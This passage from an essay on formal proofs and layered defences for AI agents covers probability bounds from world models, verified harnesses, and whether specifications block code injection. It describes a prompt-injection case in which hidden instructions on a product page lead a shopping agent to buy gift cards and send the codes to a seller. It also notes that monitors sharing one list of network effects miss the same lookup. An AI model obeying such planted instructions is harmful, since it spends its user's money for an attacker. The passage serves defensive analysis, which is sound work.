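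For example, suppose that an agent sends a confidential summary to ten colleagues, and that the world model puts the probability that any given colleague forwards it at no more than 0.1%. The probability that at least one of them does so is then at most

10 × 0.1% = 1%

This holds for every probability in the range, even if the colleagues influence each other. So a proof can establish something about people's behaviour, contrary to the strongest form of the sceptics' claim.

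But the result depends on the 0.1%, which no proof can supply. If the true figure is 5% and the colleagues decide independently, the probability that someone forwards the summary is about 40%, even though the proof's arithmetic is correct. Engineers can often justify such a figure for a machine part with years of failure data, but past data may be a poor guide to how people respond to text written by a persuasive AI system, especially if the system or an attacker is looking for the exceptions. Assuming a wider range would be more honest, but if the range extends to 100%, the proof no longer limits the probability that someone forwards the summary.

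Dalrymple and colleagues accept that safety also depends on starting conditions that the laws of physics don't determine, and they want to infer those conditions cautiously from data. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good world models will become, and how soon. For emails, payments and laboratory orders, nobody has yet shown a world model that would justify a strong guarantee about the final outcome.

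### Proof as one layer of defence

Some researchers who apply proofs to AI security want a proof only to rule out departures from a program's specification. They expect other safeguards to handle mismatches between the specification and the world. They often compare these layers of protection to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but few holes go through the whole stack. They would verify the software around a neural network, such as the programs that encrypt connections or confine an agent. They don't try to prove that the network itself behaves well, partly because proofs about even tiny networks have required a lot of resources.

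Using several layers of protection fits the evidence better than hoping for a single proof of safety, provided the layers don't all fail for the same reason. If a monitor misses the name lookup because its list of network effects leaves it out, a second monitor using the same list will miss it too. Disconnecting the computer from the network blocks the lookup even if nobody thought to list it. A ten-minute delay before each email is sent gives the user a chance to notice that it is addressed to the wrong Dana, and a spending limit at the bank works even if the harness has a false contract for its payment tool.

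One member of this camp doubts that proofs will soon cover any programs with external effects. This doubt is reasonable for the varied and changing tools of a typical agent, but too pessimistic for narrow systems, since verified servers, a kernel and a shell already exist.

### Does any specification prevent a takeover?

There is also an argument that a modest specification can protect against attacks its authors never considered. The argument concerns *code injection*, in which an attacker sends a program data and gets the program to run it as code. Attackers have found many ways to do this, but on this argument a specification doesn't have to exclude them one by one.

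Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every answer be positive. An attacker who could make the service run arbitrary code could make it answer 0. A proof that the answer is positive for every input therefore also shows that no input lets an attacker run arbitrary code.

In 2026, a verification researcher made the general argument, which has the same form. Let S be the set of traces that the specification permits, and let b be any trace outside S that code running in the program's place could produce. If some input let an attacker run arbitrary code, the attacker could choose code that produces b. But the proof shows that the program's trace is in S for every input, so no such input exists.

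The argument is sound, but it needs a proof that covers the level where an injection would happen. A proof about the source code alone isn't enough if an unverified compiler can produce machine code in which data overwrites code. The proof of the verified light bulb also covers the compiler and the processor.

The argument also rules out only attacks that give the attacker enough control to produce b. A bug that lets an attacker change how long the addition takes, but not the answer, doesn't contradict the specification. A bug that runs the attacker's code in a separate process that can read private files but can't affect the answers doesn't contradict it either.

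For a narrow service, this is still a strong result. The light bulb's specification permits so little that an attacker couldn't make the controller join a network of hijacked computers without violating it, so the specification needs no explicit rule against hijacking.

An agent's harness gets the same protection for its own code. If a proof shows that the harness never sends email outside the company, no message can inject code that makes it do so. But an attacker who uses prompt injection can leave that code intact and influence which calls the model proposes, because the harness is supposed to carry out any permitted call. The attacker can then try to bring about the worst trace in S. If the permitted calls include a shell, the specification even allows arbitrary code to run, and only the limits around the shell still restrict the attacker.

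Suppose a shopping agent may spend up to $500 on its user's card. Spending $501 is forbidden, so the argument applies, and a proof can show that nobody can take over the harness. Hidden instructions on a product page may still cause the model to buy $500 in gift cards and send the codes to the seller. Each call is within the limit, and the trace is in S. To prevent this purchase, the user needs a smaller S, such as one that excludes gift cards or allows deliveries only to the user's own address.
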